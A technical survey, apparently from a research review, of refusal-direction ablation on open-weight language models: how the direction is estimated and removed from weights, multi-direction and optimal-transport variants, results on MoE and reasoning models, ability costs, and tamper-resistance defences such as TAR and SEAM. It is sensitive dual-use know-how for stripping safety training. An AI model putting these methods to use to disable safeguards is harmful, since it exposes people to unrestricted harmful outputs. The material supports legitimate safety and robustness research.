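| Llama 2 7B | 22.6 | 79.9 |
| Llama 2 13B | 6.9 | 61.0 |
| Llama 2 70B | 4.4 | 62.9 |
| Qwen 7B | 79.2 | 74.8 |
| Qwen 14B | 84.3 | 74.8 |
| Qwen 72B | 78.0 | 79.2 |

Llama 2's default system prompt contains long instructions to avoid harmful content, while Qwen's only describes the model as a helpful assistant. Yet giving Llama 2's prompt to the Qwen models hardly protected them (75.5% and 78.0% for the two smaller ones), so the difference seems to come from how strongly Llama 2 responds to such instructions. An attacker who runs the model locally can delete the system prompt, so the right-hand column better measures the threat. The left-hand column shows that an edited Llama 2 can still refuse when the context encourages it to.

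Removing any direction might disturb a model enough to stop it refusing, so a random direction is a useful control. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) includes this control in a test on Falcon-Mamba, a state-space model, which has no attention and carries information forward in a compressed running state. Removing the model's own refusal direction gave an attack success rate of 41.5%, compared with 9.0% for a random direction. Directions taken from two transformers, Llama and Mistral, and rotated into Falcon-Mamba's coordinates gave similar rates of 44.0% and 45.0%. Quite different architectures therefore seem to represent refusal in a similar way.

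### Where the direction comes from

Arditi and colleagues also measured how closely the activity of four base models lined up with the refusal directions of the corresponding chat models. It lined up strongly on harmful prompts and weakly on harmless ones, much as in the chat models. Apparently, the base models already distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones, and safety training connected that distinction to refusing rather than creating the direction. This may partly explain why subtracting checkpoints isolates safety so badly, since a direction that both checkpoints contain does not show up in their difference.

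The paper names the refusal direction for its effect, and acknowledges that the direction might instead represent harm or danger. According to *Minionese* (2026), a benchmark of safety across languages, Zhao and colleagues found in 2025 that models represent harmfulness at the end of the user's request and refusal at the template tokens after it. Some jailbreaks suppress the refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful.

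A refusal direction computed in one language also works in others. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, translated harmful and harmless prompts from English into 13 other languages and tested models from four families on 572 harmful requests per language. Removing a direction computed from English prompts alone greatly increased compliance in every language in which the models had refused. Removing directions computed from German, Chinese or Thai prompts also worked across languages, raising compliance close to or above 90% in the three models tested. For comparison, the unedited Gemma 2 9B complied with 0.4% of the English requests.

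Wang and colleagues found that the difference between a model's average activations on harmful and harmless prompts points in roughly the same direction whatever the language, which is why removing the English direction also reduces refusals in other languages. Yoruba was the exception, because the models rarely refused in it before any edit. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, complied with 83% of the Yoruba requests. Even in Yoruba, removing the English direction raised Gemma's compliance from 57% to 87%. An attacker therefore doesn't need contrast prompts in the language they intend to use, and a developer can't protect a model by adding refusal training in more languages if all of it relies on the same direction.

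### Why the estimate is imperfect

Arditi and colleagues describe their work as proof that such a direction exists, and don't claim that their method is the best way to find it. The difference between the two averages includes everything that separates the two sets of prompts, not just refusal.

One unwanted part of *r* lies along the harmless average. If harmful prompts push the stream further in a direction that harmless prompts also push it, that direction ends up in *r*, and the edit removes something that ordinary answers rely on. *Projected Abliteration* (2025), an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, proposes subtracting from *r* its component along the harmless average before editing the weights, to remove only the part of the difference that matters for refusal. In the worked example, suppose the harmless average points along (1, 0, 0). Taking that component out of (0.6,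 0.8, 0) leaves (0, 0.8, 0), which becomes (0, 1, 0) at unit length. The edit then turns (1, 2, 3) into (1, 0, 3), leaving the first coordinate unchanged.

The edit also makes weights smaller. The vector (1, 2, 3) has a length of 3.74 before the edit and 3.03 after, a loss of 19%. Later layers therefore receive a weaker signal from the edited component, including the parts of the signal unrelated to refusal. *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (Young, 2025) describes a norm-preserving variant that changes the directions of the weights but restores their sizes. Here, multiplying the edited vector by 1.24 would restore its old length and keep it perpendicular to *r*.

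The choice of contrast prompts also matters, and matching their topics to the harmful requests can make the method fail. Most people who use the method compare harmful requests with general harmless ones, about cooking or grammar for example, so the difference mixes refusal with subject matter. Petrov (2026), in *On the Failure of Topic-Matched Contrast Baselines in Multi-Directional Refusal Abliteration*, tried to remove the subject matter by comparing, for instance, requests about hacking with harmless questions about network security. Qwen 3.5 2B refused all ten test prompts before the edit. Editing any one of six layers brought refusals to zero with unmatched prompts, but no edit at any strength brought them below nine with matched prompts.

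Petrov attributes this to size, since the matched difference was only about a tenth as long as the unmatched one. Size could be the whole explanation only if the code left the vector at its original length, because scaling it to a unit vector makes short and long differences equally strong. Another possibility is that random variation between prompts makes up more of a short difference, so it may point the wrong way even after rescaling. The test used only ten prompts and one small model of an unusual hybrid design, so the result suggests that the method is sensitive to the choice of prompts but doesn't establish which prompts work.

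### One direction, a cone or several?

The title of the 2024 paper states that refusal is mediated by a single direction, and three groups have since disputed this. They interpret the claim differently. It can mean that one direction is enough to control refusal, that only one direction can control it, or that different refusals use the same direction.

In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) argue that many directions can control refusal. They searched for vectors by gradient descent instead of averaging activity. A vector scored well if removing it made the model answer harmful requests, adding it made the model refuse harmless ones, and removing it left other answers unchanged. They then extended the search to cones. A cone contains every combination of a few basis vectors in which none is multiplied by a negative number. For example,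 the cone built on (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) contains (0.6, 0.8, 0) but not (0.6, −0.8, 0). In models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, they found cones of up to five dimensions whose directions control refusal, although more of the directions worked badly as the number of dimensions grew.

Wollschläger and colleagues found that basis vectors at right angles to each other don't necessarily represent separate mechanisms. Removing one direction also weakened the model's activity along another in later layers, because those layers compute their output from what earlier ones wrote. The researchers then searched for directions that don't affect each other like this and still found several. In Gemma 2 2B, removing these together worked better with each one added, and removing four or more worked better than removing the ordinary mean difference. Removing several mean differences from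 different layers did not bring this improvement, so an attacker can't get it just by collecting more directions with the standard method.

This search requires training, not just forward passes. It leaves the model's weights unchanged but uses gradients through the whole model to train a vector. Its target answers come from the model itself, after ordinary direction removal. Anyone could then apply the trained vector with the usual formula.

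Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, asked whether models refuse everything in the same way. They computed a separate direction for each of 11 categories, including crime, hate speech, and requests that are incomplete or beyond the model's abilities. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarity between these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Adding any of them still had nearly the same effect. The model refused more and more requests of every kind, and only the style of refusal varied, from moral objections to complaints that the question was unclear.

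Removal was less uniform. The table shows the share of previously refused requests, drawn from all the categories, that each model stopped refusing.

| Direction removed | Qwen 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| From general safety prompts | 12.5% | 14.1% | 1.8% |
| From hate speech prompts | 6.5% | 19.1% | 0.4% |
| From prompts about crime | 48.3% | 39.1% | 14.1% |
| From a mixture of all 11 categories | 87.1% | 69.5% | 81.1% |

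The bottom row still uses a single direction. Joad and colleagues conclude that refusals share a common core, with smaller features for particular subjects and styles. An average over one category includes too much that is specific to that category, while an average over many gets closer to the core. An attacker therefore has a reason to vary the harmful prompts. A failed edit is also weak evidence that a model is robust, because the attacker may have used a narrow set of prompts.

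The results are more compatible than the papers' titles suggest. The 2024 paper found that removing one well-estimated direction is often enough to suppress most refusals. Other directions also work, and that one direction doesn't capture everything a model does when it declines a request. Having several directions to choose from helps attackers more than defenders, because a developer who protects one may leave others usable.

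### Removing several directions

If refusal occupies a range of directions, removing more than one might catch what removing a single direction leaves behind. But when the directions are not perpendicular, removing one can restore part of another that was already removed. Suppose the attacker removes *r* = (0.6, 0.8, 0) from (1, 2, 3) and then removes *s* = (1, 0, 0). The first step gives (−0.32, 0.24, 3) and the second gives (0, 0.24, 3), which again has a component along *r*, of 0.8 × 0.24 = 0.19. To remove both completely, the attacker first replaces them with perpendicular vectors that span the same plane, here (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). Removing these gives (0, 0, 3).

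Piras, Mura and colleagues (2025), in *SOM Directions are Better than One*, looked for several closely related directions. They used a self-organising map, which fits a small grid of points to a cloud of data, to place 16 points among the recorded activity on harmful prompts. Subtracting the average for harmless prompts from each point gave 16 candidate directions. An automated search then tried sets of two to seven directions, removing those in each set one after another, and kept the set whose removal produced the most harmful replies. A map with only one point settles close to the ordinary average for harmful prompts, so the original single-direction method is a special case of this one.

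The table gives attack success rates in per cent on HarmBench, with each model's default system prompt.

| Model | Unedited | One direction | Two directions | Best set of two to seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0 | 0 | 8 | 59 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0 | 15 | 82 | 88 |
| Qwen 14B | 46 | 75 | 75 | 92 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 18 | 78 | 89 | 96 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 7 | 39 | 93 | 96 |

These gains are large, but some of them probably come from a weak baseline. With one direction, Arditi and colleagues got unsafe replies to 85% of requests from Llama 3 8B, while Piras and colleagues got 15%. The two groups used different requests, judges and contrast prompts, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but such a wide gap suggests that the single direction in the table was a poor one. Piras and colleagues also report that they could not reproduce the earlier 22.6% for Llama 2 7B. They searched for the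 sets of directions using up to 512 trials scored by a judge of harmful content, but did not do this for the single direction. The results show that combining more directions with more searching makes the attack much stronger, but not how much each contributes.

Another approach keeps the number of directions small and changes what happens along them. Direction removal sets the component along *r* to zero for every prompt. But harmless prompts don't normally have a component of zero there. They have some average value, with some spread around it, so the edit can leave the stream in a state that the model rarely meets. Optimal transport, a branch of mathematics about moving one distribution onto another at the least cost, offers a way to match the harmless values. If both distributions are bell curves in one dimension, the rule is

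$$T(x) = \nu + \frac{\sigma_{\text{harmless}}}{\sigma_{\text{harmful}}}\,(x - \mu)$$

where μ and ν are again the harmful and harmless averages and σ is the spread. If harmful prompts average 5 with a spread of 2, and harmless ones average 1 with a spread of 1, then a value of 7 moves to 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2. Direction removal would have sent it to 0. In several dimensions, a matrix calculated from the two sets of prompts takes the place of the ratio.

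Nanfack, Belilovsky and Dohmatob (2026), in *Efficient Refusal Ablation in LLM through Optimal Transport*, tested this on six Llama and Qwen models without system prompts. Applied at two layers, it had a higher attack success rate than direction removal on all six. The rate was 84% instead of 46% on Llama 2 13B, 76% instead of 58% on Qwen 2.5 32B, and 4 to 11 percentage points higher on the other four. Text quality sometimes fell, with perplexity on general text rising from 9.2 to 15.9 for Llama 2 7B, though only from 8.0 to 9.4 for the 13B model.

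Matching more dimensions did not help. On Llama 2 13B, with the change applied at one layer, Nanfack and colleagues got 81% with one dimension, 82% with two and 76% with ten, where perplexity reached 45. Most of the benefit on that model therefore came from handling one dimension better, which fits the view that a single direction accounts for most of the effect if the attacker handles it well.

This method runs alongside the model without changing its weights. The equivalence between filtering and editing depends on removing the same direction after every write, which a transformation at one or two layers doesn't do. The results are therefore evidence of how much refusal an attacker can suppress using forward passes alone, but not of what can be stored in an ordinary checkpoint.

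### What the edit costs in ability

An edited model is useful to an attacker only if it remains capable. Arditi and colleagues gave all 13 models standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics before and after the weight edit, and scores fell by less than one percentage point on average. The largest drop was on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where Qwen 7B's score fell from 48.1% to 41.8%.

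TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, was the exception. Every model scored between 1.0 and 5.9 points lower on it after the edit. Some of its questions concern conspiracies and stereotypes, and the correct answers resemble refusals because they challenge the question. When asked why the government lies about UFOs being alien ships, the original Llama 3 8B corrected the premise, while the edited one offered reasons for the secrecy. The vectors that Wollschläger and colleagues found by gradient search reduced this loss by 40% on average, so at least part of it comes from an imprecise estimate of the refusal direction rather than from the loss of refusal itself.

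How the attacker applies the edit also matters. In December 2025, Young compared automated tools for direction removal. One tool runs 50 trial edits, varying the layers and strength of the removal, to find the best compromise between few refusals and little change on harmless prompts. Two others make the edit in a single pass. GSM8K scores, in per cent, were available before and after the edit for three models.

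| Model | Original | Edit found by search | Single-pass edit, tool A | Single-pass edit, tool B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B | 44.6 | 40.1 | 43.6 | 44.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 48.5 | 48.4 | 47.6 | 48.3 |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 70.9 | 52.1 | 72.4 | 70.5 |

The search lowered math scores by 7.8 points on average, and the single-pass edits lowered them by 0.1 and 0.3. Almost all of the difference comes from one model, Yi, which lost 18.8 points. That is far more than chance would explain, since the standard error is about 1.3 points, but each figure comes from one run. Scores for general knowledge and common sense changed by less than one point on average with every tool. Young suggests that refusal and mathematical reasoning may overlap inside the model. Arithmetic over several steps is also fragile in general, because one wrong step makes the final answer wrong.

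The comparison is not quite fair to the search, because Young reports how many refusals remained only for the edits the search found. A single-pass edit that preserves ability may have removed fewer refusals. Across eight models, the search left between 2 and 54 refusals per 100 harmful requests, according to a keyword count that missed many replies that included a disclaimer and then complied. The models that kept the most refusals also tended to be the ones whose predictions on harmless prompts changed most. On those models, losing more ability did not get the attacker fewer refusals.

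Removing a refusal direction too strongly can make a model's replies incoherent. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, an overly strong removal on Mistral had an attack success rate of 92.5%, but only 3% of the replies were coherent. A high success rate is therefore weak evidence that an edit worked unless someone also checks that the replies are coherent.

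## Do newer and larger models resist direction removal?

Most results so far come from models released in 2023 and 2024, the largest with 72 billion weights. The developer of arbitrary-rank ablation, which refits each matrix separately, reports that standard direction removal handles older models easily but tends to be "woefully inadequate" on the latest ones. If that is right, recent training may have made models harder to tamper with even where no one intended it to. Many current models are also much larger, have differently built layers, or reason before they answer, and any of these changes could make direction removal less effective.

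### Older and newer releases compared

In November 2026, Young tested the developer's report on five pairs of models. Each pair had an older and a newer release from the same family, 9 to 23 months apart. Young ran 100 trials of each edit and kept the one that left the fewest refusals without changing the model's first token on harmless prompts by more than a set amount. Young then gave the edited model 972 harmful prompts, nearly all of which had not been used in the search, and counted the refusals with an automatic judge called WildGuard.

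The four larger pairs each received three direction-based edits: the plain difference of averages, the norm-preserving variant, and the removal of four directions found with a self-organising map. The small Qwen pair received these three and a fourth. The table's middle columns give the change in refusals from the older model to the newer one, in percentage points. The last column gives the share of prompts each model still refused after the direction-based edit that worked best on it.

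| Pair | Unedited models | Direction-based edits (average) | Arbitrary-rank ablation | Best direction-based edit, older → newer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B → Qwen3.8-27B | +13.1 | +10.7 | +34.4 | 3.9% → 14.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B → Gemma 4 31B | +1.0 | +4.7 | −26.0 | 45.2% → 40.4% |
| OLMo 2 32B → Olmo 3.1 32B | +0.8 | +36.9 | −2.5 | 3.6% → 41.7% |
| Mistral Small 2409 → 3.2 | +17.9 | −1.2 | −0.7 | 3.7% → 4.0% |
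| Qwen2.5-7B → Qwen3.5-4B | +16.4 | +17.3 | +14.2 | 12.2% → 18.0% |

Three of the newer models refused more than their predecessors before editing, so a higher refusal rate after editing doesn't necessarily mean they resisted the edit. Young therefore also measured the share of prompts refused by each original model that its edited copy still refused. After direction-based edits, this share was 43 percentage points higher for Olmo 3.1 than for OLMo 2. It was 13.5 points higher for the newer small Qwen than for its predecessor, but the margin of error includes zero. In each of the other three pairs, the newer and older models differed by less than 7 points.

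Some of the differences are also due to chance in the search. When Young repeated all ten searches on the small pair with different random starting points, the remaining refusal rate changed by a median of 9.4 points and a maximum of 25.2. The 14.2-point increase after arbitrary-rank ablation disappeared. If runs vary this much at every level of refusal, four of the ten changes after editing are too large to be chance: the direction-based increases for OLMo and the small Qwen pair, the Qwen increase after arbitrary-rank ablation, and the Gemma decrease after it. If runs vary less near 0% and 100%, as rates often do, only the OLMo increase is too large. There isn't enough data to tell which assumption is right, and both use results from small models to predict how much runs vary on large ones.

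The choice of prompts mattered most for Gemma. Of the 972 prompts, 200 were requests for malicious code that Young had compiled. On those, Gemma 4 kept 49 points more refusal than Gemma 2 after direction-based edits, but on the public test sets it kept 7 points less. The OLMo increase appeared on both groups of prompts but was much smaller on the code requests.

Arbitrary-rank ablation uses gradients, so it is not strictly a training-free edit. It left 0.6% of prompts refused in Gemma 4 and 11% in Olmo 3.1, while the best direction-based edit for each model left 40% and 42%. An attacker who couldn't use gradients would therefore have left both models refusing about 40% of prompts, at least with Young's budget.

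That budget was small. For one of the larger models, a direction-based search took a median of 18 minutes on a single graphics processor. Young also tested eight edited copies that other people had published, and four of them refused less than Young's best edit of the same model. One copy of Qwen3.8-27B refused 1.4% of the prompts, compared with 14.0% for Young's best, and one of Olmo 3.1 refused 0.7%, compared with 10.8%. Their average scores on five tests of ability stayed within a point of the originals. The table therefore shows the refusals that remain after a short search, and a more persistent attacker can expect fewer.

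### A mixture of experts with 320 billion weights

Shi, Chen and Shen (2026), in *How Fragile Is Safety Alignment at Frontier Scale?*, applied the basic single-direction method to a far larger model, GLM-5.3-Flash from the Chinese company Z.ai. It is a mixture-of-experts model, in which most layers have 288 small MLPs, called experts, instead of one large MLP. A router picks eight of these experts for each token, and one further expert runs on every token.

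Direction removal works on an ordinary transformer because the attacker can find every matrix that writes to the residual stream, those writes add up in one stream, and one direction accounts for most of the refusal behavior. All three assumptions are in doubt for GLM-5.3-Flash.

In an ordinary transformer, editing tools can find the writing matrices by name. GLM-5.3-Flash has 12,479 of these matrices, and over 99% belong to experts. The software that runs the model packs each layer's experts into one large block of numbers for speed. Common editing tools don't recognise the matrices inside the block, so they skip it without reporting an error. Shi and colleagues measured the effect of this omission by removing the direction from different groups of matrices while the model ran on 256 harmful prompts.

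| Matrices edited | Prompts still refused |
|---|---|
| None | 94.9% |
| Attention | 91.0% |
| Ordinary MLPs and always-on experts | 93.4% |
| Routed experts | 80.1% |
| Attention, ordinary MLPs and always-on experts | 88.3% |
| Ordinary MLPs, always-on and routed experts | 65.4% |
| Attention and routed experts | 40.8% |
| All | 17.3% |

A tool that searches for matrices by name finds only those in the fifth row, so it removes less than 7 of a possible 78 points of refusal. Three-quarters of the full effect appears only when the attacker edits all the groups together. After any incomplete edit, the unedited matrices can put the direction back. Splitting layers into experts makes the edit easier to get wrong, but it doesn't protect the model from an attacker who finds all the matrices.

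GLM-5.3-Flash also carries four residual streams instead of one and mixes them between layers. The mixing step only multiplies each whole stream by a number and adds the results. Unlike a rotation, this can't bring back a direction that the attacker has removed from every stream. For example, the vectors (−0.32, 0.24, 3) and (1.28, −0.96, 1) from the earlier worked example have no component along *r* = (0.6, 0.8, 0). Half of one plus half of the other is (0.48, −0.36, 2), whose component along *r* is 0.6 × 0.48 − 0.8 × 0.36 = 0. Any other mixture also gives 0, so the extra streams don't prevent direction removal.

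Where the attacker removes the direction does affect how many prompts are refused. Erasing it from the streams only at the end of each layer left 27% of the prompts refused, compared with 17% when Shi and colleagues removed it from every write. Within a layer, the MLP reads what attention has just written, so it may use the direction before it is erased.

The assumption that refusal depends on a single direction held up fairly well. Removing that direction cut refusals on StrongREJECT, a public set of harmful requests, from 99% to 32%, while removing a random direction at right angles to it left refusals at 99%. Removing a second direction as well made little difference.

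Shi and colleagues then saved the edit into the model's file. The model stores most of its weights as 8-bit numbers, and rounding the edited weights back to 8 bits restored a little of the removed direction. Even so, refusals on seven sets of harmful prompts fell by 41 to 89 percentage points. They fell from 97% to 8% on the set where the edit worked best, and from 100% to 48% on the set with the most refusals left. The four ability tests showed no detectable change, but they were too short to rule out a drop of up to 3.7 points on one of them.

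The remaining refusals were concentrated in a few subjects. On StrongREJECT, the edited model still refused 62% of requests about violence, 50% about sexual content and 48% about hate, but only 15% about illegal goods. On HarmBench, it refused none of the 31 requests about cybercrime and 16% of the 19 about chemical and biological harm. Shi and colleagues tried to remove the remaining refusals by computing sets of one to 12 directions from violent, sexual and hateful requests alone. Refusals on new requests of these kinds fell from 99% to between 20% and 47%. The larger sets also left more replies unfinished, up to a fifth. So the edit leaves some safety training in place, but mostly not for the technical requests where a model's knowledge would most help an attacker. These figures are for one model, and some categories contain only a couple of dozen requests.

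### Where reasoning models refuse

A reasoning model writes out its working, called a chain of thought, before its final answer. A chat model without one has to start refusing or complying at its first token, but in a reasoning model that choice could come at any point in the chain.

Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2026), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, studied four reasoning models with 7 to 20 billion weights. Three are distilled, meaning they learned to reason by imitating a larger model. The fourth is OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, which was trained to reason about safety policies in its chain of thought. For each prompt they generated five chains, and for each chain five answers, scored from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full compliance). The scores depended on which chain an answer followed, which wouldn't happen if the decision to refuse or comply came before the chain. In the two models distilled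 from DeepSeek-R1, answers to the same prompt varied about half as much when they also shared a chain. In GPT-OSS-20B the standard deviation fell from 0.045 to 0.003, so the chain almost completely determined the outcome.

They next looked at prompts that the model refused after some chains and complied with after others, and regenerated the rest of the chain from each sentence onwards. In the distilled Llama model, the first sentence often determined whether the model refused. On one request about identity theft, it refused in all 15 runs when the chain began with a statement that "someone is asking me" for this, but complied almost fully when the chain began with an attempt to work out how somebody might do it. In GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome was determined more gradually over the whole chain.

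Direction removal still works on these models. Yamaguchi and colleagues computed one direction from activity at the end of the prompt and another from activity during the chain of thought, and removed each in turn. The table shows the share of 487 harmful and borderline prompts that each model mostly refused.

| Model | Before | Direction from the prompt removed | Direction from the chain removed |
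|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 38.7% | 10.1% | 0.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 29.8% | 4.1% | 3.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.0% | 8.5% | 7.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 93.4% | 7.0% | 3.5% |

The edit was less reliable on 24 prompts that all four models had always refused, with average compliance ranging from 0.29 to 0.89 depending on the model and the direction. The edit also damaged these models more than ordinary chat models, whose scores typically fell by less than a point. Most scores on hard mathematics, science and reasoning tests fell by 5% to 30% of their original value. With the prompt direction removed, GPT-OSS-20B failed to finish 40% of its reasoning chains, compared with 2% before, and some of its output was endless repetition or gibberish.

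In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of a model's chain of thought from that of its internal activity. They subtracted the refusal direction from the residual stream of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B as it ran on 100 harmful prompts that the unaltered model always refused. The model complied with 39% of the prompts when it kept its original chain of thought and 70% when it had none, so the original reasoning helped maintain the refusal. It complied with 94% when it could write a new chain under the same intervention. The unaltered model, given that new chain, still complied with 48%.

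An attacker who edits the weights has no reason to keep the old chain of thought. The edited model writes a new one, as in the 94% case, so the 39% doesn't show that reasoning protects a model. *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (2025) reports a similar result for a larger model, with an attack success rate of 91% after removing one direction from Qwen3-14B.

Studies disagree about whether direction removal works on GPT-OSS-20B. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) finds that no single direction removes the model's refusals. Removing a direction taken from the end of the prompt reversed 4% of them, and removing one taken from the last token of the chain of thought reversed none. Removing a direction averaged over the chain of thought stopped 88% of the refusals, but only by making the output incoherent. Yamaguchi and colleagues used similar directions on the same model and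 often got detailed harmful answers. The two groups used different prompts and counted broken output differently, which may explain part of the difference in results. The failed edits are weaker evidence than the successful ones, but both studies found that the edit easily damages this model.

Neither of the larger studies shows how much reasoning protects a large model from direction removal, because Young switched reasoning off and Shi and colleagues ran GLM-5.3-Flash at a low reasoning setting.

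### Why an edit may leave refusals behind

A newer model might spread refusal over more directions, so that removing one leaves more behind. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, measured this in an OLMo 2 model with a billion weights, using a quantity called the stable rank. Collect the differences between the model's activity on each harmful prompt and its average on harmless ones into a matrix. If σ₁, σ₂ and so on are the strengths of the matrix's separate directions, strongest first, then

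$$\text{stable rank} = \frac{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 + \dots}{\sigma_1^2}$$

Strengths of 10, 1 and 1 give 1.02, which is close to a single direction. Three strengths of 10 give 3.

Labunets attributes a low stable rank to the way refusals begin. If every refusal in the training data opens with the same word, every example pushes the model's activity towards that word, and so in much the same direction. To test this, Labunets trained copies of the model to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions with between 1 and 16 different opening words, and compared the copies at similar refusal rates. More varied openings produced a higher stable rank, and removing a single direction then reversed fewer refusals. Labunets didn't try removing several directions, and doubts that varied openings would be a complete defence.

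Young names this as a possible reason for Olmo 3.1's resistance but did not measure the model's stable rank. The results give this explanation some support. Olmo 3.1 still refused 42% of prompts after four directions were removed, compared with 65% and 68% after the two single-direction edits. OLMo 2 refused 27% after the four-direction edit and only 4% after the better single-direction edit. The edits also differ in other ways, so this is weak evidence.

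Architecture is the explanation that has been measured most directly. Editing tools miss experts in GLM-5.3-Flash, and the Gemma and OLMo models that Young tested have a rescaling step between each output matrix and the residual stream. This step multiplies each coordinate by its own learned number. Suppose the edit has turned a component's output into (−0.32, 0.24, 3), with nothing along the refusal direction *r* = (0.6, 0.8, 0), and the step then doubles the second coordinate. The vector added to the stream is (−0.32, 0.48, 3), which has a component of 0.19 along *r*. Correcting the norm-preserving edit for this lowered refusals by 3 to 20 points on the four models affected. The correction lowered refusals more on the newer model of each pair, but Olmo 3.1 still refused 57 points more often than OLMo 2 after it. The correction also reduced Gemma 4's average ability by 21 points, including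 a 53-point drop on a programming test.

Later layers might also rebuild what the edit removed. Young cites earlier work in which layers partly made up for a deleted component, but nobody has measured this in the newer models. The closest evidence is from Yang and colleagues, who found that the original chain of thought restored some of the refusal their intervention had suppressed. In that case, the refusal returned through the text the model reads back rather than through its later layers.

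Finally, the attacker may have estimated the direction badly. When Shi and colleagues deliberately left 558 of the 4,096 coordinates out of their estimate, the resulting direction still had a cosine similarity of 0.90 with the original. But after they removed it, the model still refused 69% of prompts instead of 16%. The layer also matters. Directions from layers 20 and 22 worked, but one from layer 25 did not.

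This may have happened with Gemma 4. Young's plain difference-of-averages edit did not reduce the model's refusals, and it still refused 90% of the harmful prompts. Other researchers have blamed similar failures in Gemma 3 on a few coordinates with very large values that dominate the average, but Young did not test whether that was the cause here. The norm-preserving edit, which is also training-free, halved Gemma 4's refusals under the same budget. Someone who tried only the plain edit would have concluded that the model resists direction removal.

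## What do tamper-resistance methods assume about attackers?

Developers trained the models tested so far to refuse harmful requests, but not to keep refusing after someone changes their weights. Since 2024, several research groups have tried to make refusal survive such changes, mostly to defend against fine-tuning attacks. Each method interferes with the attacker's training differently, and how it does so determines whether it could also hinder a training-free edit.

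### Training against simulated attacks

The best-known method is TAR (tampering attack resistance). In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2025) assume an attacker who can change the weights freely but has a limited computing budget, "such as fine-tuning for 500 steps". They exclude attackers willing to spend a large part of what pretraining cost, because those attackers could train a model without safeguards instead.

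The defender first adds an ordinary safeguard. To protect dangerous knowledge, this is a round of training that pushes the model's internal activity on dangerous text towards fixed random vectors. To protect refusals, the model's existing refusal training is enough. The defender then strengthens the safeguard by repeating four steps:

1. Fine-tune a copy of the current model on harmful data for 64 steps, as an attacker would.
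2. At intervals along the way, measure how far the copy is from behaving safely, and compute the gradient of that loss.
3. Apply the average of these gradients to the original weights, not to the copy.
4. Train the original weights to keep their predictions and internal activity on harmless text.

With θ for the weights, the defender is minimising

$$\lambda_{\text{TR}}\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\big[L_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\big] + \lambda_{\text{retain}}\, L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

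The first term is the average loss after a simulated attack, the second is the damage to ordinary ability, and the two λs set their relative weight. The third step in the list relies on an approximation. An attack moves the weights from θ to θ + δ, where δ depends on θ. An exact gradient would have to account for that dependence through all 64 steps, which would take too much computation. Tamirisa and colleagues instead treat δ as fixed, so the gradient at θ + δ can serve as the gradient at θ.

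The choice of loss mattered a great deal. An earlier approach tried to maximize the attacker's loss, but when models trained that way were attacked, the loss rose sharply in the first few steps and then fell again. For dangerous knowledge, TAR instead trains for high entropy in the attacked copy, meaning that the copy spreads its probabilities evenly over all possible next tokens. This kept the attacker's loss high throughout the simulated attack. For refusals, TAR trains for the attacked copy to still prefer a refusal to a harmful answer.

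TAR worked much better for suppressing knowledge than for preserving refusals. Tamirisa and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions used as a proxy for knowledge useful in making weapons. The undefended model answered 70.5% of the biology questions correctly, where guessing would give 25%. Across 26 fine-tuning attacks, the TAR model averaged 35.2%, while models protected by four other methods averaged between 61% and 66%. However, TAR lowered accuracy on other subjects from 67.3% to 54.7% before any attack. In the refusal tests, fine-tuning attacks had an average success rate of 63.9% against TAR, compared with 72.5% against the undefended model, and TAR lowered the model's conversation score from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10.

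How well TAR resists an attack also depends on whether the defender simulated something like it. One attack trains the model on harmless text first and then on biology text. When the defender hadn't simulated this attack, it restored accuracy to 58.7% on average. After the defender added a 64-step version to the simulations, the 500-step version reached only 29.7%. Tamirisa and colleagues reasonably take this as evidence that a defender can patch weaknesses one at a time. It also means that the protection is weaker against attacks the defender didn't simulate, and all the attacks they simulated were fine-tuning runs.

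### Making harmful training backfire

*Self-Destructive Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and Wang, 2025) introduces SEAM, which is meant to make a model useless if an attacker trains it, rather than to prevent the training. The defender computes two gradients, one for the loss on harmful questions with harmful answers and one for the loss on ordinary questions with ordinary answers. The defender then trains the model to lower the cosine similarity between the two, so that they point in opposing directions. An attacker who trains the model to reduce the harmful loss then increases its loss on ordinary questions.

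A small change Δ to the weights changes each loss by roughly the dot product of its gradient with Δ. Suppose a model has two weights, and the gradients are *g*ₐ = (1, 0) for the harmful loss and *g*ᵦ = (−0.8, 0.6) for the ordinary loss, which have a cosine similarity of −0.8. A fine-tuning step of size 0.1 on the harmful loss gives Δ = (−0.1, 0). This lowers the harmful loss by 0.1, as the attacker wanted, but raises the ordinary loss by 0.08.

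Two more terms support this one. The first is an unlearning term that raises the loss on harmful answers in advance, so an attacker needs more steps, which do more damage to the model. The second trains the model on refusals, which Wang and colleagues found preserves ability better than training on ordinary text. Lowering the cosine similarity directly would require second derivatives, which are impractical to compute for billions of weights, so the team estimates the effect by comparing gradients at slightly different weights.

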